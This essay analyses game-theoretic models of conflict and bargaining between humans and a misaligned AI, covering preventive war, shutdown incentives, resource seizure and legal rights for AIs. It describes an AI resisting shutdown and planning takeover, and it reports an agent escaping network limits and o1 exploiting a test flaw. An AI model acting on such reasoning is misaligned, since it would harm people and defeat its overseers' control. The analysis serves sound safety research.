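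The payoffs rest on four assumptions. A successful attacker gains resources that the other side would have used. Attacks destroy some of what exists. Attacking is better than having to defend. And a war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack does. The result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size.

But the assumptions do not determine the order of the payoffs. An attacker that gains some resources but destroys others could end up with more or less than 3,000. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that two other games are possible, and changing one number at a time produces both.

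| Game | Both attack | Lone attacker | Its victim | Both at peace | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 3,000 | Both attack |
| Assurance game | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 3,000 | Both at peace, or both attack |
| Chicken | −1,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 3,000 | One attacks and the other yields |

In the assurance game, a lone attacker gets only 2,000, perhaps because it loses the benefits of trade. Each side then wants to do whatever the other does, and with these payoffs it should stay peaceful as long as it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to attack. In chicken, mutual attack is worse than defeat, so each side would yield if it were sure that the other would attack. In one equilibrium, neither is sure and each attacks with a probability of two-thirds, so both attack 44% of the time.

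Salib and Goldstein concentrate on the prisoner's dilemma because it applies widely and is the hardest of the three to escape. They compare it with the state of nature, a condition without law. But Baliga and Sjöström point out that Thomas Hobbes, the best-known theorist of that condition, thought most people would choose peace if they could be sure that others would too, as in an assurance game.

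None of these games quite fits an AI that expects to lose, though its own payoffs are those of an assurance game. Suppose victory is worth 5,000 to the AI, peace is still worth 3,000, and its chance of winning is 5% if it attacks first and 1% if humans do. Attacking peaceful humans would be worth 250 to it, so it would much rather leave them alone. If humans attack, resisting is worth 50 and giving in is worth nothing, so it resists.

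Whether there is peace then depends on the humans. If they still prefer shutting the AI down (5,000) to living with it (3,000), they will attack and the AI will resist, though it will almost certainly lose. If living with it is worth more to them than shutting it down, peace is stable. Humans could also give a losing AI a reason to accept shutdown. A 10% chance that they would restart it later and let it have the 3,000 would be worth 300 to it, more than the 50 it could expect from resisting.

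The people who decide whether to shut down an AI may not have the same payoffs as humanity as a whole. Salib and Goldstein observe that a company gets most of the benefit from shutting down its misaligned AI, while much of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else. Police, courts and soldiers would back the company if the AI resisted, and the AI might treat all of them as opponents. A company and its AI could therefore face a prisoner's dilemma even if the game is an assurance game for humanity as a whole.

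Repeating the game does not help much. In ordinary life, people cooperate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas because they can punish a cheat in the next round, but the loser of a successful takeover or a permanent shutdown has no chance to retaliate. Salib and Goldstein propose changing the payoffs by giving AIs certain legal rights, so that peace becomes worth more than attack.

### Is peace unstable if the AI has nothing to lose?

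Saklakov combines a similar game with the model in which an AI weighs cooperating under a constant threat of shutdown against taking control. Humans can trust the AI or shut it down pre-emptively, and the AI can cooperate or fight. Humans do worst when they trust an AI that fights.

According to the paper's theorem, no peaceful equilibrium is stable if the AI would lose nothing by confronting humans. An AI that would gain by fighting will betray humans who trust it. Humans can foresee this, so they try to shut it down first, and the AI then has no reason to cooperate. If the AI would lose by fighting, peace can be an equilibrium, because neither side would gain by breaking it.

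The informal proof is sound when the AI would strictly gain by fighting. It is weaker when the AI would neither gain nor lose. The AI then does no better by betraying humans, and humans do no better by shutting down an AI that cooperates, so trust and cooperation are still an equilibrium, though a fragile one.

The theorem also treats the chance of shutdown as fixed, even when humans have chosen trust. If trust meant that they would never shut the AI down, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would do slightly better by cooperating than by taking control, and peace could hold. In practice, humans could not quite reduce the chance of shutdown to zero. If this AI lost nothing else through confrontation, it would prefer cooperation only when its chance of shutdown was below about one in 10,000 per step. If it also lost ten steps' reward, the limit would be about one in 800. Companies routinely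 retire old models, so they would have to change that practice a great deal to meet either limit.

Even when the AI would lose by fighting, the theorem establishes only that peace can be an equilibrium, not that it will be the outcome. Saklakov notes that humans may attack an AI that never meant to fight, merely because they suspect it. Developers therefore need to make an AI peaceful and also have some way of knowing that they have succeeded.

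### Keeping a war limited

Countries at war often leave some weapons unused and some targets alone. Goldstein argues that this would be harder in a war between AIs and humans, and uses another assurance game to explain why. If both sides fight a limited war, each gets 0.4. If both fight without limits, each gets 0.1. If only one side respects limits, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

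Enemies can rarely negotiate such limits during a war, so they rely on focal points, options that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose them. When Schelling's readers had to pick the same positive number without talking to each other, they tended to pick 1. Armies may stop at a river or a coastline, and they may avoid poison gas altogether because a partial limit on its use would be hard to recognise. A limit also works better if both sides have something comparable to lose, as when a government spares enemy cities in the hope that the enemy will spare its own.

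AIs may have no cities for an enemy to spare, and no civilians, since any copy of a system might be able to fight. An AI may not see nuclear or biological weapons as different in kind from other weapons. Human cities contain data centres, so an attack on an AI could kill many people even if its planners wanted to avoid this. Distance helps to keep human enemies apart, but it offers little protection on the internet.

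Goldstein suggests creating the missing symmetry. AIs could have their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that there would be a border to fight over and to stop at. Another suggestion adapts the physicist Leo Szilard's proposal for published "price lists". Each human city would be matched with a particular cluster of computers, and if an AI destroyed the city, humans would destroy the cluster. Governments seem unlikely to publish such a list, but AIs may already have things they would want an enemy to spare, such as stored copies of themselves. An agreement that humans would not erase AIs' last copies and AIs would not attack hospitals would be lopsided but easy to understand.

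The lack of limits mainly affects how bad a war would be, but it can also make one more likely to start. If neither side believes a small clash will stay small, each has more reason to make its first strike as heavy as it can. But expecting a ruinous war also makes both sides more willing to settle, so the overall effect is uncertain.

### Promises that software could keep

Preventive wars happen because the rising side cannot commit now to limiting its demands later. No court could enforce an AI's promise not to overthrow humanity because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, nobody would be left to sue if the AI broke it. But an AI might be able to modify itself so that it could not break the promise. In the two-year example, peace would be possible if the AI could make itself unable to demand more than 0.56 next year and humans could check that it had done so.

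A 2026 forum post, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, describes how commitments between AIs might work. Each AI chooses a program to set its demands, and the program can take into account what the other AI's program would do. For example, an AI could demand everything if it could prove that the other would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. Developers might make such commitments visible by training an AI in a particular way and then examining its inner workings with tools. An AI could also hand its decisions to a successor that both sides had inspected.

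Better commitments do not guarantee peace, because two AIs can bind themselves to incompatible demands, such as 50% and 70% of the total. An AI may refuse to find out what its opponent has committed to, so that the opponent gains nothing by committing first. A reader of the post suggested commitments that punish excessive demands proportionately instead of starting a war. In the reader's example, two AIs that each insist on 51% destroy a little of each other's share and end up with 47% each, which wastes only 6% of the total.

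The post deals with bargaining between AIs and leaves out private information and the choices of human developers. A government cannot rewrite itself to keep its word, so humans would remain the party whose promises are harder to trust. How much that matters depends on who is gaining power. If the AI is growing stronger, it has to make the binding promise, and software may be well suited to that. If the AI accepts an off-switch, humans gain power and have to promise not to misuse it, which is harder to guarantee. An AI's promise would make preventive war less likely only if it survived many rounds of self-improvement, and nobody has yet shown that it would.

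### Can humans act first at present?

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. In August, after a security breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, it halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its newest models for two weeks and paused its largest training run, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI said many jobs involving its Astra models, which it thought might have a critical level of hacking ability, would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure computers.

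According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company's new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious behaviour. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the job.

This arrangement was tested in practice on 20 September. An AI agent that was supposed to search for information without internet access got past its network restrictions and sent an outside chatbot 18 requests for help with the task. The automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the job by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap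 was closed and had tested the system further.

Humans can therefore still act first against some of the most capable AIs in the world, and at least one company will accept a delay to do so. But the agent in September was trying to get help with a search, not to survive. Two and a half hours might have been far too long if it had been trying to copy itself elsewhere. The pauses also applied to only one company, and The Next Web reported in August that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, said it had no need to slow down.

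Being able to halt an AI faster can make a first strike more or less tempting, depending on when the halt works. If it works only before the AI acts, it gives humans a better first strike and the AI more reason to move before they do. If it also works afterwards, the AI gains less by moving first. In the earlier example, the AI's chance of victory was 50% if it attacked first and 5% if humans did, and a settlement could hold only if war would destroy at least 31% of the resources. If a reliable halt cut the 50% to 20%, a settlement could hold as long as war would destroy at least 13%.

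## Competition for resources with a far stronger AI

An AI that is certain to win a war has no reason to leave humans more resources than it would lose by fighting. Goldstein points out that this loss shrinks as the gap in power grows, and that models of strategy therefore stop applying when the gap is large enough, just as they do not apply to people stepping on ant-hills.

The bargaining model technically still applies, but it implies that the AI can take everything. If humans are to keep anything, something other than the losses a war would cause has to protect them, perhaps the value of their work or the AI's slight concern for them. Even an AI that never attacked anyone could make the planet unlivable as a side effect of its own projects.

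### How strong would the AI have to be?

Salib and Goldstein argue that only an extraordinarily powerful AI could ignore the losses a war would bring. It would need weapons that took few resources to invent and make, that left the world's resources untouched, and that worked before people could respond. People who know they are going to lose can still burn crops and wreck factories, as retreating armies have done, so that the winner gets less. Salib and Goldstein suggest making this threat automatic, with a system that could destroy things an AI valued if the AI took over. They compare it to Russia's "Dead Hand" system, which could launch nuclear weapons even if the country's leaders were dead.

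The threat would weaken as the AI became better at rebuilding. Losing the world's chip factories might set it back by years if it still depended on human industry, but by only a month if it could replace them that quickly. Humans also have no way to destroy some resources, such as sunlight and the iron in the Earth's crust.

### Would an AI leave Earth its sunlight?

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, rejects the claim by some supporters of rapid AI development that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has so much more to offer. An advanced AI might surround the Sun with collectors that captured nearly all of its light. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of that light, so the AI would lose very little by leaving a gap for Earth. But $77 is about the same fraction of the French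 businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 without some reason to want the stranger to have it, even though he would hardly notice the loss.

Yudkowsky presents this as a reply to one bad argument, not as a proof that AI will kill everyone. An AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so easily, and the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. (This leaves out the energy lost in growing food.)

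The argument also assumes that at least one AI would want all the sunlight it could get. Yudkowsky expects this partly for commercial reasons. If an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that persist with hard problems, and an AI with modest wants might itself build an ambitious one to serve it. Yudkowsky illustrates persistence with a hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program it was supposed to attack had failed to start, so the model found a flaw in the test system, used it to start the program, and got the answer that way. That is evidence of resourcefulness on an assigned task, which is very different from wanting all the Sun's energy. But if there were many AIs, the assumption would be true even if only one of them wanted that much.

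In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, readers objected to the analogy. Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, over a million times the $77 in the analogy, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. The reply was that he gives to causes he values, and nothing makes a particular stranger one of them. Whether an AI would spare Earth therefore depends on whether it would value humans, which the analogy doesn't settle.

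Barnett objected that killing people makes sense only if the AI gains more than it loses. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, for example, but it would lose more than it gained. Barnett thinks an AI would face human resistance, would have to break established norms, and would look untrustworthy to other AIs. Another commenter answered that an AI with advanced nanotechnology could kill people using almost no resources. A little extra energy early on might also let its spacecraft reach stars that the expansion of the universe would otherwise put out of range. Both sides are comparing a very small gain with a very small loss, and nobody has measured either. The damage to an AI's reputation may be the larger loss, but it matters only if there are other AIs that it has to take into account.

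### Comparative advantage

Trade could give an AI a reason to keep people around even if it did not care about them. Economists have long known that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. They call this principle comparative advantage. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries, which need the following amounts of labour to make hot dogs and buns:

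| | 10 hot dogs | 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| **Freedonia** | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| **Sylvania** | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Suppose each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia has to work for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. But if Freedonia made 60 buns and 15 hot dogs while Sylvania made 45 hot dogs, Freedonia could swap 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Each would end up with the same food, but Freedonia would work for only 25 hours and Sylvania for 45.

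Both gain from trade because they give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. In the time it takes each to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5, so any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog benefits both. This would still be true if Freedonia became a thousand times faster at everything, which is why some people expect a superintelligence to keep trading with humans.

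However, the principle compares trade only with no contact. A contributor to the discussion of *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that the principle assumes each side has the option of being left alone. Even if both sides gain from trade, one might gain more by killing the other and taking its goods.

Suppose a person's work is worth 5 a day to an AI, and the land and energy that keep the person alive would be worth 50 a day to it. If the AI pays the person 2 a day, it has these options:

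| What the AI does | Gain per day |
|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone | 0 |
| Trades | 3 |
| Takes the land and energy | 50, minus the cost of seizing and holding them |

The AI does better by trading than by having no contact, but it does better still by taking the land, unless it would lose more than 47 a day by doing so. If it has to fight only once and then keeps the land for ever, only a very large loss would deter it. An AI with a discount factor of 0.99 per day would accept a one-off loss of up to 4,700 to gain an extra 47 a day. With a discount factor of 0.9999, it would accept a loss of up to 470,000.

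European colonists traded with Native Americans and still took most of their land. Yudkowsky argues that this happened because Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on.

Low wages could be a problem even if the AI never took anything by force. A landowner could rent land to the AI for up to 50 a day and live well, for as long as the AI respected the arrangement. But someone with only labour to sell would earn at most 5 and would be competing with the AI for resources worth 50. A reader of *AGI will not make labor worthless* objected that comparative advantage guarantees work but not enough to eat. The reply was that high wages are indeed not a mathematical certainty, but that humans are unlikely to be displaced as horses were, because they are far from perfect substitutes for AIs and so can specialise, and because rising productivity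 creates demand for things that people can make.

### Why people don't trade with ants

A common reply to hopes of trade with AI is that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that this reply mistakes the reason we don't, since ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, looking for leaks inside walls or driving other insects away from crops. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. Grace estimates that for $5 a day they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, a job for which human cleaners in the United States charge about $35 an hour.

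People can't force ants to do this work, and they can't trade for it either, because they can't tell ants what they want or what they would give in return. Even a simple deal would help both sides. If the ants in a kitchen understood that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving, nobody would need to poison them. An AI could talk to humans, so the two would not face the main obstacle to trade between humans and ants.

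Grace is right that the inability to communicate stops people from hiring ants, but communication would not always protect the ants. Someone who builds a house on an ants' nest wants the ground. A builder who could talk to the ants might warn them to move next door. Humans could move out of an AI's way only if it left them somewhere to go.

Grace also accepts that ants can do many things humans can't, while there may eventually be nothing humans can do that AI can't. She adds that AI could become very powerful before that happens, so people might still have specialised uses for a while.

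### How long could human work stay valuable?

Salib and Goldstein think people could remain useful to AIs for a long time. For a while, people may remain better at some jobs, perhaps because there is little data to train AIs on them or because robots are clumsy at delicate work. AIs trained on human writing might even prefer to have humans do certain tasks. Salib and Goldstein don't expect people to stay ahead at anything forever, so their long-run case depends on comparative advantage.

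They give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer should hire the accountant, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost work. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might be better than people at maintaining its own computers, but any computing power it used for maintenance would be unavailable for finding primes. It might prefer to give people something, perhaps the formula for a vaccine, in exchange for doing the maintenance. A more capable AI would lose more by diverting its computing power, so human help could become more valuable to it as it improved.

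Whether a far stronger AI would gain more from trading with people or from attacking them depends on which resource it is short of. People don't need computer chips to survive, so an AI short of chips can benefit by hiring people. They do need energy, so in Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein argue that a more powerful AI would be less likely to face this shortage because it could, for example, build fusion reactors.

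The figures from the earlier example show how much this could matter. If robots needed chip time worth 60 a day to do one person's job, and energy was so plentiful that the person's land and energy were worth only 10, the AI would do better to hire the person. But an AI that could build fusion reactors could probably build chip factories too. Once chips became cheap, robots might do the same job for 1 a day, and the AI would have no reason to give up even 10 to keep the person alive.

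In the long run, a worker therefore has to be more useful than the best machine the AI could build with the same resources. Nate Soares makes this point in *But why would the AI kill us?*, partly a reply to Grace, arguing that an AI would stop trading with you once it could rearrange your atoms into a better trading partner. People keep cows partly because they cannot yet turn the same materials into something more useful, and cultured meat could change that. Salib and Goldstein's argument seems strongest for the period when AI is already very powerful but still depends on factories and power stations it cannot quickly replace.

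### Thompson's model: sanctions and rival AIs

Thompson examines how humans might fare as they lose one protection after another. The AI in his model does not care about human welfare and can buy the zinc it needs from humans or steal it.

Thompson starts with an AI that a government can still punish by, for example, fining it, limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access. Suppose buying the zinc is worth 4 to the AI, stealing it without being punished is worth 10, and stealing it and being punished is worth −5. If the theft would harm humans by 8 and punishing the AI would harm them by only 3, the AI can expect punishment, so it buys the zinc. If punishing the AI would harm them by 9, they would do better to accept the loss, so the AI steals. Even if punishment would harm humans by only 3, they would not punish a theft that harmed them by 2. Thompson accepts that some AI crime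 may go unpunished, just as societies tolerate some human crime because perfect enforcement would be too expensive.

A government cannot punish a high-power AI. But if several equally strong AIs each control a different area, people can move some of their production from one area to another. An AI that takes everything one year will then get much less in later years. If it is patient enough, it will take only part of what people produce, so that they keep producing in its area. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

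This works only if people can leave and the rival AI would take less from them than the first one would. Thompson suggests that the rival might need less zinc or be kinder. The AIs also must not agree to keep people from moving.

In a comment under Soares's post, Paul Christiano called conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI with the whole future ahead of it would lose very little by delaying its growth by a few days to spare people, but that delay could make it lose a war against an equally powerful AI. AIs racing each other to build weapons and factories might therefore destroy people, although AIs competing to attract human workers would protect them.

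### A single dominant AI

Thompson next supposes that one AI rules everywhere and nobody can escape. His idea of a rational autocrat comes from the economist Mancur Olson's work on dictators, who may gain more by taxing their subjects every year than by robbing them once. People whose property has been seized have less reason to keep producing and may be unable to.

Let *S* be what the AI gains in the year it seizes everything, *s* what it gets in each later year, and *T* what it could collect each year in tax. The AI's discount factor is δ. Taxing for ever is worth

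*T* / (1 − δ),

and seizing everything is worth

*S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging shows that taxing is at least as good if

δ ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*).

If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, the threshold is 4/8, or 0.5. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 would get 60 from taxing and only 28 from seizing everything. Thompson expects an AI to be patient enough because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself.

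The threshold depends heavily on how much the AI could produce after the seizure. This table keeps *S* at 10 and *T* at 6.

| Yearly yield after seizure (*s*) | Lowest discount factor at which taxing is at least as good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 6 or more | None |

Thompson assumes that *s* is smaller than *T*, and the result fails without this assumption. If the AI could use people's land, energy and mines to produce 8 a year with its own machines, seizing everything would give it 10 in the first year and 8 a year after that, compared with 6 a year from taxing. Seizure would be the better choice however patient the AI was. Greater patience would increase its advantage, because the AI would give more weight to the later years, when seizure would still yield more than taxing. With a discount factor of 0.9, seizure would be worth 22 more than taxing,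 and with 0.99 it would be worth 202 more.

Thompson expects *s* to stay below *T* because of comparative advantage. The AI would have better uses for its computing power than producing zinc. Salib and Goldstein make the same argument, so the tax model cannot support their case independently. If machines made people uneconomic, both arguments would fail.

The AI might also tax people only until it no longer needed them. Suppose its discount factor is 0.95 and its own machines will be ready from the seventh year, when they can produce 8 a year from people's land and mines. If it seized everything earlier, it would be left with only 2 a year until the machines were ready. Taxing for ever is worth 120, and seizing everything now is worth about 136. The best plan is to tax people for five years and seize everything in the sixth, which is worth about 152. During those five years, the AI's government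 would look stable and fairly moderate.

Thompson points out that an AI might limit its own power to encourage people to produce more. If the AI could credibly promise never to take more than half of what people produced, they might produce so much more that it would collect more than before. But a high-power AI would need some way to make that promise binding, and it would want to keep it only while people's output mattered to it.

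Even if taxing humans remains the better choice for the AI, their lives could be very bad. Thompson argues that an AI that enslaved people would avoid gratuitous cruelty, since torture makes people less productive. It would provide food, healthcare and education if these increased what it could extract. By the same reasoning, it would have no economic motive to care for people too old or ill to work, or to keep more people alive than it could profitably use.

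### Making the AI pay in advance

The last and bleakest version of the model gives the AI only one chance to take zinc from people. It therefore has no reason to hold back for the sake of taxing them later, but it cannot steal what they have not yet produced. If people produce only enough to survive, robbing them is barely worth the effort. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's study of bandits and traders in west central Africa before colonial rule.

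The AI can then ignore people or pay them in advance to produce more. If ignoring them is worth 3 to it and the zinc would be worth 5, it should pay as long as it values later delivery at least 60% as much as immediate delivery. In the model, people deliver the zinc because the AI would otherwise take what little they had.

This works only if the AI wants something that people have to choose to make. If it wants their land, refusing to work will not discourage it, because in the earlier example the land is worth 50 a day whether or not people farm it. The AI might also threaten people who refuse to work, which this version of the model leaves out. After people delivered the zinc, it could take back any payment they had not used up, so they would do better to ask for things it could not take back, such as vaccinations or meals, than for money.

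Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that humans can neither punish the AI nor escape from it, and that the AI is impatient. But this is true only if the AI values people's future work more than whatever it could do with their resources. Otherwise, even a very patient AI would have reason to take everything.

### Paying an AI that needs nothing

An AI that produced everything it needed would have no reason to tax people or trade with them. It might still harm them, for example by polluting the air. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop. This applies an argument by the economist Ronald Coase, who showed that if the costs of bargaining are low enough, the victims of pollution can pay the polluter to reduce it whenever the harm to them exceeds the polluter's cost of doing so. Thompson adds that the greater the harm, the more reason humanity has to find a way to pay.

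But humans can make a deal only if they have enough to offer the AI. Suppose pollution from an AI's factories costs humans 1,000, and moving the factories would cost the AI 10. Humans would gladly give up more than 10 to prevent the damage, but they could not make a deal if everything they could offer was worth only 2 to the AI. If they owned something worth 20 to it, they could make an offer, but an AI that could seize the same thing at a cost of 1 would have no need to accept.

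To persuade the AI to pollute less, people would have to offer something it values and cannot easily take, perhaps willing cooperation or knowledge that exists only in their heads. The more self-sufficient the AI is, the harder it will be to find such a thing. The AI could also threaten to pollute more to get more from people. In the discussion of *Comparative advantage and AI*, one contributor says that a side with very little leverage might get no better offer than a painless death in return for not resisting.

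Compensating the AI could work if it lost almost nothing by sparing people. If it lost 0.001 by moving the factories instead of 10, the 2 that people could offer would be more than enough. The AI might accept even less, such as the chance to study a living civilisation. Thompson's suggestion is therefore more useful for preventing harm that the AI could easily avoid than for persuading it to give up something it wanted.

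### Harm without an attack

An AI could kill people through indifference, without attacking them. It might build so many factories and power plants that the oceans boiled, and never treat humans as an opponent. That would not be a war, but it could kill just as many people. An AI that set out to defeat humanity would have to consider what it could lose by fighting. If an indifferent AI did not expect a fight, threatening it with heavy losses in a war might not change its plans.

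In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt says AIs might kill people to gain or keep control, because they want people dead, or as a by-product of industrial expansion. He guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of all people will die on average and there is a 25% chance of human extinction. He attributes the largest part of this to industrial expansion, which he gives a 15% chance of causing extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

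The estimates are not higher because the AIs would probably give up very little by sparing people. Greenblatt thinks it would delay their expansion by less than a month, and almost certainly by less than a year, which would lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually use. They would lose even less by keeping people alive in shelters while wrecking the rest of the planet. Even a very slight preference for keeping people alive could therefore be enough to prevent deaths from industrial expansion. It would do much less to prevent killings that an AI needed to carry out to win a war.

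Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs would have at least this slight motivation at about 85%. It might come from their training, or from a deal with some other civilisation that wanted humans to survive. He thinks there is a 20% chance that it would not be enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that AIs would have it and that it would be enough. It might fail if the AIs were very impatient, if they were racing each other, or if they never got around to acting on such a minor goal. A billionth of everything an AI will ever own is a tiny amount, but in its first years Earth might be almost all it had. If it cared mainly about those years, sparing humans could mean giving up much of what it wanted. Greenblatt adds that most kinds of impatience would also make an AI less interested in taking over and more willing to accept a deal.

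Christiano makes a similar argument in reply to Soares. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people already spend far more than that on preserving the environment and on many other things that don't benefit them. Christiano doubts that we can be confident an AI would lack any such concern for the civilisation that created it.

Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. An AI might care about something resembling humans and replace us with a version it liked better. A reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. The AI might also care too little to keep us alive, a possibility raised in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. It might spend $1 to keep a person alive when the air, food and shelter that person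 needed on a dismantled planet cost far more.

This disagreement has a large effect on the estimates. If there is an 85% chance that the AI would care somewhat about people, and a 20% chance that this concern would be too weak to save them from industrial expansion, the chance that it would save them is 68%. If the chance that the AI would care is 12% instead, the result falls to about 10%. Neither side has direct evidence, since nobody has observed an AI with the power to make such a choice.

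*John Clark Levin's Shortform* argues that people would fight back if an AI were destroying their surroundings, and that they could die purely as a by-product of its activities only if they lost all their power almost at once. An AI that began by ignoring people might then have to either change its plans or defeat the human resistance. Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, and thinks anything in between is less likely.

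An AI with no interest in people might also attack first to stop them building a rival AI. Soares thinks that killing everyone would be easier than watching them well enough to prevent this. Carl Shulman replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human being using far less than a trillionth of its resources. If Shulman is right, an AI that even slightly wanted people alive would not need to kill them for its own security, but they would live under permanent guard with no way to regain control.

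## Rights, contracts and deals meant to make peace pay

An AI has more reason to keep the peace if it would lose something by starting a conflict. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that the law let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights, even though they aren't conscious and pursue goals their customers may not share.

Salib and Goldstein start from a prisoner's dilemma in which threats of punishment would do little to deter an AI that already expects to be shut down, because it has nothing more to lose.

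### A right not to be deleted

The law could instead forbid companies to delete an AI or to change its goals without its consent. A company could still make the AI work constantly, or give nearly all the AI's computers to a newer system. In Salib and Goldstein's model of such a law, humans either exploit the AI or leave it alone, and the AI either attacks or obeys.

| | Humans exploit the AI | Humans leave it alone |
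|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI obeys** | AI 1,500, humans 3,500 | 3,000 each |

Humans get more by exploiting the AI, whatever it does. An AI that expects this gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. Both sides do better than if they both attacked, but the peace depends on humans exploiting the AI. If they left it alone, they would be in more danger, because it would get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by obeying.

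The result also depends on the exact payoffs. Without the law, humans would get 5,000 from an AI that didn't resist, and the law transfers 1,500 of that to the AI. If it transferred less than 1,000, the AI would attack. If it transferred more than 2,000, humans would prefer to leave the AI alone, and the AI would then attack them. If a lone attacker got 3,999 instead of 5,000, the transfer would have to be more than 1,000 but less than 999, which is impossible.

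Salib and Goldstein correctly conclude that no right of this kind could produce a safe equilibrium in that case, but the right could still make an attack less likely. With a transfer of 1,500, the AI would obey humans who exploited it and attack humans who left it alone, while humans would prefer to leave an obedient AI alone. In that game's only equilibrium, the AI attacks about a third of the time, whereas it would always attack without the right.

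A more basic weakness is that humans lose whatever the AI gains. They would be better off repealing the right as soon as they could do so safely, and the AI can foresee this. If the AI is also growing stronger, humans have the usual motive for preventive war.

### Why trade is different

A contract can make both sides better off. Suppose a seller owns something worth 1 to her and a buyer would get 6 from it. If the buyer pays 3, each ends up with 3. Without the sale, each would have 1. But if nobody enforces the agreement, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing. The seller is also tempted to take the money and keep the goods, so neither trusts the other enough to trade.

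A court removes the incentive to break a contract by making whoever breaks it pay damages. In Salib and Goldstein's example, both sides then get 2 if one of them breaks the contract and 3 if both keep it. Each does better by keeping it, whatever the other does.

Similarly, an AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. At present, the other party could refuse to pay, or the AI's owner could confiscate the payment. Contract rights would therefore do little for an AI without property rights. It would also need the right to sue anyone who deliberately damaged it, since people who were free to destroy it could dictate terms. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones because they could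 not recover a debt from someone in prison.

No court could enforce a promise not to overthrow humanity, so Salib and Goldstein rely on a long series of small trades to make peace worth more than war. An attack would end all trade. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then 1,667 trades are worth 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. A side that expects enough trades should therefore not attack.

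### Does trade really beat attack?

An AI deciding whether to attack should compare attacking with the trades still to come, because it has already received the benefits of earlier ones. For peace to be the better choice, it must therefore expect at least 1,667 more trades each time it decides. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation requires trade to have no fixed end.

Their appendix nevertheless describes a game of only three rounds in which the players cooperate. Each completed trade is worth 4, so three trades are worth 12, while an attacker ends up with 10 in total, whatever it earned before. Cooperation depends on that rule, because an attacker that kept the 8 from its first two trades could attack in the last round and finish with 18.

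Impatience also limits what trade can achieve. Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. But for a sufficiently impatient AI, no number of rounds is enough. If its discount factor is δ, endless trade is worth

3 / (1 − δ),

which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994 per round. With a discount factor of 0.999, endless trade is worth only 3,000.

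How much the AI has to value future rewards depends on how often the two sides trade. If they trade once a day, it has to value a reward a year away at more than about 80% of the same reward now. If they trade once an hour and still gain 3 each time, a value of less than 1% could be enough.

Even a perfectly patient AI will prefer to attack if it thinks trade is likely to end. If there is a 0.06% chance per round that humans will repeal its rights or shut it down, open-ended trade is worth no more to the AI than an attack. AIs would therefore need legal rights that they expected to last.

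### Why both sides still need trust

If future trade is worth more than 5,000 to both sides, peace is an equilibrium, but war is one too, because an AI that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by continuing to trade. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that contract rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

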